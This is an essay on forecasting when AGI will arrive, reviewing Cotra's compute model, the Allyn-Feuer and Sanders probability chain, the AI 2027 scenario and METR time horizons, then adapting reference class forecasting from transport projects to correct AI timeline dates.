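Alexander relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Cotra's assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, against figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but they expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, when the figure was about 3-fold.

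The table shows how long a trillion-fold increase would take with each input corrected. It assumes constant growth, so it doesn't reproduce the published dates, but it separates the effects of the two errors.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for a trillion-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Physical computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
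| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

The largest error was therefore to underestimate algorithmic progress, a factor the model included. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The accelerant that she and Davidson left out was the length of training runs. Companies now train each model for longer, which gives it more computation. This omission mattered much less than the low figure for algorithms, so a forecaster who checked the model only for missing factors would have overlooked the larger error.

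Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress in her own forecast because researchers could not work directly on a machine that nobody had built, as they could on a narrow test, and because such a machine might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

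These were sensible reasons to expect delay, much like those forecasters use to correct for the planning fallacy, but they made the forecast worse. Her caution accounts for roughly four of the nine years that the low figure for algorithms added in the table. The rest came from the choice of reference class, which was matching an old image-recognition result. Researchers had already made most of the available gains on that easy task, and later work found much faster progress on harder ones.

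Davidson's version added another accelerant, AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander thinks this effect has barely begun, so leaving it out can't explain why growth from 2020 to 2025 was faster than Cotra expected. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

### What the corrected inputs leave open

Nobody can yet check the other half of the calculation, how much computation AGI needs. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor he considers most plausible, a human brain that has to plan over hours or days, barely changes the result. He admits that this may have been luck.

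If AGI arrives in 2030, the duration ratio for Cotra's median of 2053 will be 10/33, or 0.30. If AGI needs far more computation than the anchors suggest, her date could still be too early. Alexander's main argument for 2030 is that it matches what people in the field now expect, and they could be wrong too.

Her range of uncertainty was also too narrow, if current expectations are roughly right. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had blamed the narrow range on the model's use of single values for uncertain growth rates. Allowing even a modest chance of 3-fold algorithmic progress would have given the early dates more weight.

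Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected to the whole method. He expected that if existing techniques were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. AGI could therefore come early through either fast progress with known techniques or the discovery of new ones. Alexander thinks the first has happened so far.

### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took the opposite approach and listed everything that has to go right. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. To meet the paper's high standard, AI would have to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour and be in use on a large scale by 2043.

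They gave each condition a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had already come true, then multiplied the ten figures.

| Condition | Probability given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
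| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that a depression doesn't delay AGI past 2043 at 95%, because they assumed about a 10% chance of a depression in twenty years and a 50% chance that it would cause such a delay. Their 70% chance of avoiding a delay from war largely reflects the risk that China invades Taiwan, since even sanctions after an invasion could stop most of the world's production of AI chips.

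Removing the five derailments raises the estimate only from 0.4% to 1.1%, because the chance of avoiding all five is already 38%. Most of the pessimism comes from the technical conditions, especially cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought today's hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years, so better software would have to make up the difference.

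### Routes around the conditions

Multiplying ten probabilities produces a small number for almost any subject; even ten conditions at 80% each give only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this and named two mistakes that would make the method unfair: ignoring alternative routes, and failing to raise later probabilities once earlier conditions have come true.

Critics accused them of both. If AI systems become good at research before they can control robots, they could help design the robots, as well as better chips and training methods. A very efficient algorithm could also make the cost and chip conditions easy to meet. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five independent quantities, each following a bell curve, is above average by requiring all five to be above average. That gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%, when the right answer is 50%, because a high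 value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection, saying that their conditions were generic enough to cover most routes. They also said they had adjusted for dependence between the conditions. They assumed that in a world already close to AGI, companies would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but war and regulation would also be more likely.

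In a later reply to critics, Sanders agreed that AI might first become excellent at AI research and then learn other tasks quickly, and he was open to a higher figure for the learning condition. But he expected real-world practice to remain a bottleneck, as it had been for self-driving cars, because a simulation can't reproduce everything that happens on a road.

His point about practice depends on timing, which shows how much dependence between conditions can matter. Algorithms that arrive in 2028 leave 15 years for everything else, while those that arrive in 2038 leave five. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and each of four later conditions has a 90% chance in the early case and a 30% chance in the late one. Each condition then has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying the averages gives 13%. But the actual chance that all four are met is 33%, nearly all of it from the early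 case. A forecaster who conditioned correctly would use 60%, 75%, 84% and 88% for the four conditions in turn, because each success makes it more likely that the algorithms came early.

People may find it hard to raise the later figures that far. Listing ten possible failures could also make failure seem more likely, as support theory predicts. If there is a 5% chance that some unlisted route makes most of the conditions unnecessary, the total rises from 0.4% to more than 5%. An answer below 1% therefore requires near certainty that no such route exists, which is hard to justify for a technology nobody has built.

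The derailments are still a useful part of the essay because models like Cotra's don't explicitly account for a war over Taiwan. The estimate can't be proved wrong until AGI arrives or 2043 ends, and AI that did most office work but little physical work would not refute it.

As evidence of his judgement, Allyn-Feuer cites his 2016 prediction that highly automated cars would not be on or near the market by 2021. He considers it correct, which is fair if "on the market" means widely used, but not if it includes Waymo's first small public service.

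### The year in AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario follows a fictional American company whose AI speeds up its research through 2026 and fully automates its coding in early 2027. By the end of that year, the company's AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project included many numerical predictions so that people could check them.

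Many readers took 2027 to be the AI 2027 team's central forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and Lifland's was 2031. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median then moved later, but changing the year in the story would have taken a lot of work, and the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years.

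A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can come well before her median year. Suppose she gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she gives a 77% chance that AGI won't exist by the end of 2027.

### Grading the scenario

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events take about 1.54 times as long as in the scenario (1/0.65). The project's August 2026 update estimated the pace at 70–90%, with 75% as its working figure. At 75%, events take about 1.33 times as long. In the scenario, coding is fully automated by the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. Multiplying 21 months by 1.33 gives 28 months,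 or August 2027.

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the scenario's $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. Faulty problems that OpenAI later found in the benchmark may explain part of that shortfall.

The scenario also got a low grade on how much AI speeds up research on AI software, because AI Futures Project had revised its starting estimate. After the scenario was published, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. AI Futures Project told a reader that it had lowered its estimate for early 2025 as a result. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old one for the start of the year, so the measure appears to have barely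 changed, even if AI's contribution grew in between.

The grade also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged categories instead of individual predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. For the August update, the graders dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the furthest behind, so the rise from 65% to 75% is not clear evidence that progress sped up.

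The scenario's own writers assigned these grades, and the ratio of 1.54 measures the scenario's schedule, not their forecasts. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding around the end of 2027. That is later than in the scenario but earlier than Lifland's own median for a similar milestone, which was 2030. He doubts that the pace will continue.

### Medians that moved both ways

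The table shows the two men's median forecasts for AGI over time. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though their earlier definitions varied somewhat. The last row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
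| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2021 Lifland deliberately allowed for the possibility that people drawn to AI safety expect AGI too soon. In 2022 he moved his AGI date ten years earlier because of that year's MATH and MMLU results. He had corrected for a real selection effect, but his forecasts of AI progress were too low.

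Kokotajlo's forecasts have also missed in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that in 2021 he predicted AI would beat humans at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in late 2022. That took about a third of the time he had allowed. In 2025, he led work on a scenario whose schedule has so far proved too fast.

In 2025, the team moved its median forecasts to later dates, partly because it corrected its model and partly because of METR's trial. Several newspapers reported a much larger change because they compared the scenario's most likely year with the new medians.

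In early 2026, Kokotajlo again moved his median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The dates moved because of faster growth in the length of tasks AI could complete and the rapid adoption of coding tools.

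The August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier again. The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Only some of the team had assumed this before, so the new dates aren't strictly comparable with the old ones. Like the answers to the survey question about HLMI, the new dates leave out some of what could delay AI in practice.

AI Futures Project also introduced a simple new calculation of the time until an automated coder arrives. If AI currently makes programmers u times as fast, an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, and the speed-up's excess over 1 doubles every D months, the wait is D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months. Kokotajlo's values are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 for D, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. If u is only 1.2, the wait is 33 months. The current speed-up is the most important input, but it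 is still very uncertain. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 close to a lower bound, while the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff was 4.

The team also extrapolated from revenue and from the length of tasks, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. All three methods also rely on the same forecast of growth in effective compute, the quantity Cotra had underestimated.

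Lifland still sets his own date later than his model's, to allow for mistakes nobody has noticed. In 2025 the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and he chose 2030, which he now thinks was the closer estimate.

### METR's time horizon

These forecasts drew on METR's measure of the task length AI systems can handle, which the LEAP panelists were also predicting. METR gives AI systems software tasks that take people different amounts of time, some of which are estimated, and fits a curve to each system's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

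METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) found that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Any extrapolation therefore depends heavily on the starting year. METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) listed a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings.

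| Trend since | Doubling time | Year-long tasks from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | Early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | Autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | Late 2027 |

The fastest trend is based on the fewest systems, and in March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to a quarter. Kokotajlo and Lifland use doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, down from 5.5. Forecasters are relying on the trend most when it is hardest to check, because METR has warned since May that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

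Forecasters also disagree about how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of this requirement, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change brings the date forward by only about six months.

The assumption that doublings keep getting shorter matters far more. According to AXRP, Lifland argues for it by saying that he expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. The horizon would then be infinite, which can't happen if the doubling time stays constant. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year ones takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones.

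In one version of the model behind *AI 2027*, the first doubling of AI's time horizon took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last. All the doublings together then take no more than 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months, however many there are. A critic pointed out that this gives an infinite horizon within 45 months even if AI can at first do only tasks that take a person a few nanoseconds. The result depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on the measured level of ability. Lifland later treated the rate of shortening as uncertain, and he calls the shape of the curve one of the method's two biggest limitations.

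### What a trend line already contains

A doubling time measured over several years includes the effects of failed training runs, chip shortages and wrong turns in research, which slowed the trend, and of rising budgets, better algorithms and AI coding tools, which sped it up. A forecaster who extends the trend includes all of these at their average strength over those years.

Suppose the horizon would double every five months if nothing went wrong, but ordinary setbacks stretch the measured doubling time to six. A forecaster who then adds 20% to correct for the planning fallacy gets 7.2 months and counts the same setbacks twice.

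Forecasters can count an accelerant twice, as the AI Futures Project did with AI's help in research. Its earlier model matched the observed growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to the progress that human researchers would have made alone, although AI was already helping them. It then predicted future growth from inputs that included AI's help. Suppose people alone would increase effective compute 8-fold a year, AI's help makes it 10-fold, and task length doubles three times a year. A model that credits those three doublings to 8-fold growth, then applies the same relationship to 10-fold growth, would predict 3.3 doublings a year, although the true rate is still three. The AI Futures Project fixed this error in August 2026.

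A forecaster should adjust the trend only for conditions that will differ from those in the period it covers. Lifland expects such a change because investment, chip production and the number of researchers can't keep growing as fast as they have. If growth in effective compute fell from 10-fold to 5-fold a year, a doubling that used to take four months would take 5.7 months. In their first grading, he and his colleagues estimated that the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if they allowed for such a slowdown. A large increase in AI's contribution to research would instead speed progress up.

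Rare events also need separate treatment. The years since 2019 included a pandemic but no war over Taiwan, so the trend doesn't account for one. Adding the probability of such a war, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, is therefore not double counting.

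## How to correct a timeline forecast

Construction planners use reference class forecasting to adjust an estimate by how far off past estimates for similar projects were. AI timeline forecasters can use the same method, but they have far fewer comparable cases and must choose among reference classes, some of which suggest a later date and others an earlier one. Their correction should therefore usually be smaller than for a construction project, and the remaining uncertainty larger.

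### How the method works for roads and railways

In August 2004 the UK Department for Transport began requiring local authorities that wanted money for large transport projects to correct their cost estimates in this way. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared the cost of each of 172 completed roads with its estimate and found that 80% overran by no more than 32%. A team planning a £100 million motorway that will accept a one-in-five chance of going over budget therefore asks for £132 million. If the team will accept an even chance, it adds only 15%.

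Planners call these percentages uplifts. A team may use a smaller uplift only if it has evidence that it estimates better than the teams in the class did. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, also allows a larger uplift if the new project is riskier than the old ones. It recommends starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects.

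The method works for time as well as cost. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) defines schedule overrun as actual time minus estimated time, divided by estimated time. Adding 1 to this gives the duration ratio, so a 20% overrun is a ratio of 1.2. The table gives this ratio for the schedule overruns in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a study by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects for the Department for Transport.

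| Type of project | Projects | Median duration ratio | One in five exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Roads | 340 | 1.11 | 1.57 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| Buildings | 112 | 1.05 | 1.68 |
| IT systems | 1,318 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

A planner may have good reason to think that a new project is better or worse than most. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a longer version of the method that uses this judgement but limits its influence. Suppose a planner thinks a railway will cost $4 billion, the average for the class is $7 billion, and the correlation between such guesses and actual costs is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. The planner would use the $7 billion average if the correlation were 0 and keep the original guess if it were 1.

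### Evidence that it improves estimates

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, used data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with two common alternatives. Monte Carlo simulation runs through many random combinations of costs and task durations, and earned value management extrapolates from the work a project has completed so far. Reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

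The 2020 study for the Department for Transport also reviews several later evaluations. The method made cost forecasts more accurate for 420 building projects in Turkey, especially early in a project. It also produced a more reliable cost estimate for the Bujagali hydroelectric dam in Uganda. But Oxford Global Projects holds the database that Flyvbjerg built, so its review is not independent.

Two studies in that review, one of nine British offshore wind farms and one of ten, found that the method raises the chance of finishing on time and on budget. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a bigger budget and a later deadline would raise those chances for any project, however bad the forecast. Flyvbjerg himself warns that builders may spend a reserve just because they have it. Comparisons of forecast errors, such as the Turkish one, are a better test.

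The first practical use of the British uplifts was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million. In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup used the rail uplifts to calculate that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. A tram line opened in 2014, about three years late, at a cost of roughly £628 million in 2004 prices. Its route differed from the one Ove Arup had reviewed, so the comparison is loose. Still, the correction seems to have been in the right direction but too small.

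*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of a budgeting process that used the method, is much more sceptical. It argues that planners can't produce a cost estimate without some bias, and that trying to remove the bias is futile. One case can't outweigh comparisons across hundreds of projects, but it is a reminder that the people applying an uplift still have to decide which projects count as similar, and have to want an accurate answer. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) recommends the method to managers who want accurate forecasts.

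The 2020 study found that the method outperforms others only if there are enough past projects, and they are large enough and similar to the new one. In that study, the method worked best when planners combined it with detailed estimates of the new project. *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2017) also combines the method with a technique that extrapolates from a project's own progress.

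### Why AI strains the method

The choice of reference class matters even for ordinary projects. In 2004, a planner using a class of 46 railways had to add 40% to the budget for an even chance of staying within it. By 2020 the class had grown to 355 railways and the median overrun was 19%, so the planner would add only 19%. The median IT system worldwide takes as long as planned, but the median for the 36 British systems in the same study is 1.51 times the planned duration. A British official planning a two-year IT project would expect it to take two years based on the worldwide class and about three based on the British one.

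The differences are much larger with AI. Suppose someone forecasts that AI will be able to do most office work in six years. The table adjusts that forecast using ratios from several classes that a reasonable person might choose.

| Reference class | Duration ratio | Six years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1.2 | 7.2 years |
| Fusion projects that received their funding | 1.3 to 3 | 7.8 to 18 years |
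| Sergey Brin's date for self-driving cars, measured to the first public driverless service | 1.6 | 9.6 years |
| Benchmark forecasts for 2025 | 0.87 | 5.2 years |
| The 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark | 0.22 | 1.3 years |

A forecaster who picks a reference class after seeing these answers can get almost any date. People who argue about forecasts call this "reference class tennis" because each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own.

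None of these classes closely resembles the event being forecast. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says the method does not apply to nuclear plants whose designs differ radically, and advanced AI differs from earlier technologies at least as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts with which to judge anyone's calibration. A forecaster can still find comparable cases for parts of the problem, such as reaching a test score or turning a demonstration into a service.

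For *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, construction researchers Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers about what makes two projects similar enough to compare. They identified six properties that matter, then tested reference class forecasting on 52 real projects. Without a similar study for AI, it seems sensible to match forecasts on at least four things: who made the forecast, how they made it, how far ahead they were looking, and whether they were predicting a capability or its use.

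The Hong Kong study excluded projects that started before 1993, because estimates became more accurate after officials changed how they prepared them that year. An AI forecaster could make the same argument for dropping forecasts from before mid-2022, when the first MATH and MMLU results surprised so many people. But most later forecasts that can already be scored covered only a year or two, so they would be a poor reference class for a ten-year question. Forecasters should decide which cases to include before calculating any ratios.

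### A procedure for AI dates

These steps adapt the construction method to a small and uneven record:

1. **State the event and who made the forecast.** A stranger should be able to tell whether the event has happened. Note whether a builder or an observer gave the date, and whether it assumed a certain budget or an absence of wars and bans.
2. **Split capability from deployment.** Estimate separately when a system will first be able to do the work, and how much longer people will take to put it to wide use.
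3. **Start from a trend.** Where a reasonably long trend exists, extend it, since participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament failed to beat that simple rule. Treat a large gap between the trend and a published date as something to explain.
4. **Collect duration ratios for each stage.** Use forecasts made in the same way as the one being corrected, and include those whose events are overdue.
5. **Shift the date.** Multiply each stage by a correction factor based on those ratios.
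6. **Widen the interval.** Make it reflect how much the ratios vary from case to case.
7. **Record the result for scoring.** Write down the original date, the class, the factors and the final distribution before anyone knows the outcome.

The second step matters because the gap between capability and use varies widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The paper treats large social effects as a further stage after deployment, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

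The fourth step is easy to get wrong because a ratio applies only to the kind of forecast it came from. If company chiefs' promises have a typical ratio of 1.5, that ratio can correct another chief's promise but not a trend line, which doesn't contain the chiefs' optimism. Correcting a trend line requires ratios from earlier forecasts that also extended trends.

When recording the result, a forecaster can also name the evidence that would prompt a revision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests a few examples, including AI systems that complete multi-week software projects without help. Naming the evidence in advance makes an unwelcome surprise harder to explain away.

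### How far to shift the date

If a forecaster has only three past cases, their average ratio could easily be a fluke, so it makes sense to apply only part of the correction. Let r₁ to rₙ be the duration ratios of n past cases. The correction factor F is

F = exp[ n/(n + m) × (ln r₁ + … + ln rₙ)/n ]

The last part of the formula is the mean log ratio, which is the log of the ratios' geometric mean. The fraction n/(n + m) sets how much of that log to apply, and exponentiating turns the result back into a ratio.

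The value of m is σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the log ratios between cases and τ² is a variance expressing how far from zero the forecaster thought the true mean log ratio might be before looking at any cases. (A true mean of zero would make forecasts of this kind neither early nor late on average.) The standard Bayesian rule for combining a prior guess with an average gives the average of n independent cases a weight of n/σ² and the prior guess a weight of 1/τ², so the average's share of the total is n/(n + σ²/τ²), or n/(n + m).

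You can think of m as the number of imaginary past forecasts, all exactly right, that you add to the real ones. Setting m to 3 is the same as adding three cases with a ratio of 1.

Suppose the ratios are 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8. Their geometric mean is 1.24. With m at 3, the forecaster applies 3/(3 + 3), or half, of the mean log ratio, which gives a factor of 1.11. A forecast of 6 years becomes 6.7. Given how much these ratios vary, an m of 3 means the forecaster initially thought there was about a two-in-three chance that the true typical ratio was between 0.8 and 1.25.

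If the geometric mean stayed at 1.24, more cases would justify a larger shift:

| Past cases | Share of the correction applied | Factor | 6 years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.06 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.11 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 77% | 1.18 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 91% | 1.22 | 7.3 |

Planners with data on 30 similar railways can therefore apply nearly the whole uplift, but most AI forecasters have too few similar cases to do so. The choice of m is partly subjective, but it makes little difference in this example. With three cases, an m of 1 gives 7.1 years and an m of 9 gives 6.3.

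The number of cases, n, should reflect how much of the evidence is independent. If all three ratios came from the launch of a single product, n is closer to 1 than to 3. A forecaster can include an overdue event at the ratio it has reached so far. That makes the correction too small, but leaving the event out would usually be worse.

The same numbers can be used to set the width of the interval. The variance of the log ratio for a new case is σ² × (1 + 1/(n + m)), because the new case will vary as the old ones did and the forecaster is also unsure of the true mean. Here σ² is about 0.15, so the standard deviation is 0.41. The ends of an 80% interval are the median divided and multiplied by exp(1.28 × 0.41), or 1.7. For the median forecast of 6.7 years, that gives 3.9 to 11.4 years. This interval is probably still too narrow, since three cases give only a rough idea of how much such ratios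 vary.

### A forecast with two stages

Suppose a forecaster expects an AI system to be capable of some job in 4 years and expects employers to take another 3 years to adopt it widely, for a total of 7. She finds that forecasts of similar capabilities have tended to be too late, and that forecasts of adoption have tended to be too early. After applying the formula to each stage, she gets factors of 0.7 and 1.5. (These factors are invented for the example.)

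| Stage | Forecast | Factor | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the system is capable | 4 years | 0.7 | 2.8 years |
| From capability to wide use | 3 years | 1.5 | 4.5 years |
| Total | 7 years | | 7.3 years |

The total barely changes, but the capability date comes more than a year earlier, and the period in which the system exists without being in wide use grows from 3 years to 4.5. Anyone preparing for misuse of the system has 2.8 years instead of 4, while a government planning to retrain workers has slightly longer. If the forecaster had corrected only the total, both would have concluded that little had changed.

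Adding the two medians usually gives a figure a little below the median of the total, because times like these can overrun by much more than they can fall short. If the two stages were independent and each had the spread calculated above, the median total would be about 7.6 years.

### Three ways to get the correction wrong

The tram review shows how a planner could easily count the same delay twice. The promoters' £320 million was a base cost of £255 million plus a 25% allowance for risk and optimism. Ove Arup applied the 57% uplift to the base cost, which gave £400 million. Applying it to the £320 million would have given £502 million and covered many of the same risks twice. For the same reason, the 2020 study removed contingency allowances from old estimates before measuring how far projects overran.

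A trend line already includes past setbacks and accelerants, so a forecaster extending it should adjust only for what will change. Suppose AI tools made researchers 10% faster on average during the years the trend covers and will make them 30% faster from now on. If progress is proportional to researchers' speed, it should be 1.3/1.1 times as fast as the trend, or about 18% faster, and a six-year wait falls to 5.1 years. Applying the full 30% would count the earlier 10% twice and cut the wait to 4.6 years.

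If forecasters are too pessimistic about capability and too optimistic about deployment, the two errors won't necessarily cancel, so the date may still need correcting. They nearly cancelled in the two-stage example only because of the numbers chosen. With factors of 0.7 and 2.5, the total would be 10.3 years, and with 0.4 and 1.1 it would be 4.9. Even when two biases cancel on average, the forecaster is still unsure how large each one is, so the interval should be wider than if neither existed.

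Finally, a forecaster may have already corrected the forecast. Eli Lifland, for example, sets his date later than his model's, so a reader who adds a general allowance for overlooked problems is probably repeating his correction. It would be a similar mistake to multiply the AI Futures Project's current dates by 1.33 because the *AI 2027* scenario has run ahead of events by about that much. The team knew about the gap when it set those dates.

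This can go wrong in the other direction too. After the first MATH result, Jacob Steinhardt raised his forecasts and came close to the next year's scores. Multiplying his new forecast times by 0.22, the ratio from the first year, would have cut a sensible one-year wait to less than three months. Before correcting a forecast, it helps to check whether the forecaster has changed methods since the recorded errors. If the forecaster doesn't explain how they reached the date, a smaller correction is safer.

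### Shifting the date or only widening the interval

Some forecasters would not apply the shift. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for "broad timelines". He says well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that anyone with a narrow range must think their peers have little chance of seeing things more clearly than they do. Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He points out that even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, gives at least a 10% chance that AI will not match top human experts until after 2050.

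Ord mainly argues against planning around a single date, but his reasoning also supports widening a forecast without moving its median. The record of AI forecasts contains ratios from about 0.2 to above 3, and the direction of any shift depends on a disputed choice of reference class. A shift from 6 years to 6.7 looks trivial beside an interval of about 4 to 11 years.

For someone preparing for an early arrival, widening a forecast can matter more than shifting it. A forecast with a median of 6 years and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale gives about a 4% chance that the event will happen within 3 years. Moving the median to 6.7 years lowers that chance to about 2%. Doubling the standard deviation and leaving the median at 6 years raises it to 19%.

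For IT systems, the construction figures support widening a forecast's range without moving its median. The median system took exactly as long as planned, but one in five took more than 1.58 times as long. The 2020 study also found that as transport projects move towards approval, the risk of a very large overrun shrinks more than the risk of a typical one. If AI is similar, a very early forecast needs a longer late tail more than it needs a later median.

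The main objection is that leaving the median alone amounts to correcting it by a factor of exactly 1, which is hard to defend if many independent forecasts of the same kind have missed in the same direction. Suppose builders' projects typically take 1.5 times as long as forecast, with the same standard deviation of 0.4. For a 6-year forecast, the correct 80% interval runs from about 5.4 to 15 years. A forecaster who keeps the median at 6 years could still capture 80% of outcomes with an interval from about 2.8 to 12.6 years, but almost every miss would be on the late side, and she would be warning people about early dates that hardly ever come true.

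Disagreement between experts can also make an interval too wide. Some experts are forecasting different events, as the computer scientist and the economist were, and combining their dates into one distribution adds uncertainty about what the question means to uncertainty about the future. Forecasting capability and deployment separately removes some of that extra width. A distribution that is too wide will score worse if the event happens near its median, because doubling the width roughly halves the probability it gives to those years.

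Flyvbjerg describes reference class forecasting as both moving the best guess towards the average of the class and widening the interval towards the class's spread. The correction formula works similarly. When cases are few or contradictory, the factor stays near 1 and most of the correction comes from widening the interval. When many independent cases agree, the median moves too. Moving the median seems best justified for builders' dates for large physical projects, where the misses are numerous and mostly in one direction. It is much harder to justify for an observer's date for AGI.

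A forecaster who widens the interval but publishes only the median loses most of the benefit. Ord says most people treat a named year as the date when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Publishing a range avoids some of these complaints. The forecast in the worked example could be written as "about an even chance within 7 years, but it could well be 4 or 11."
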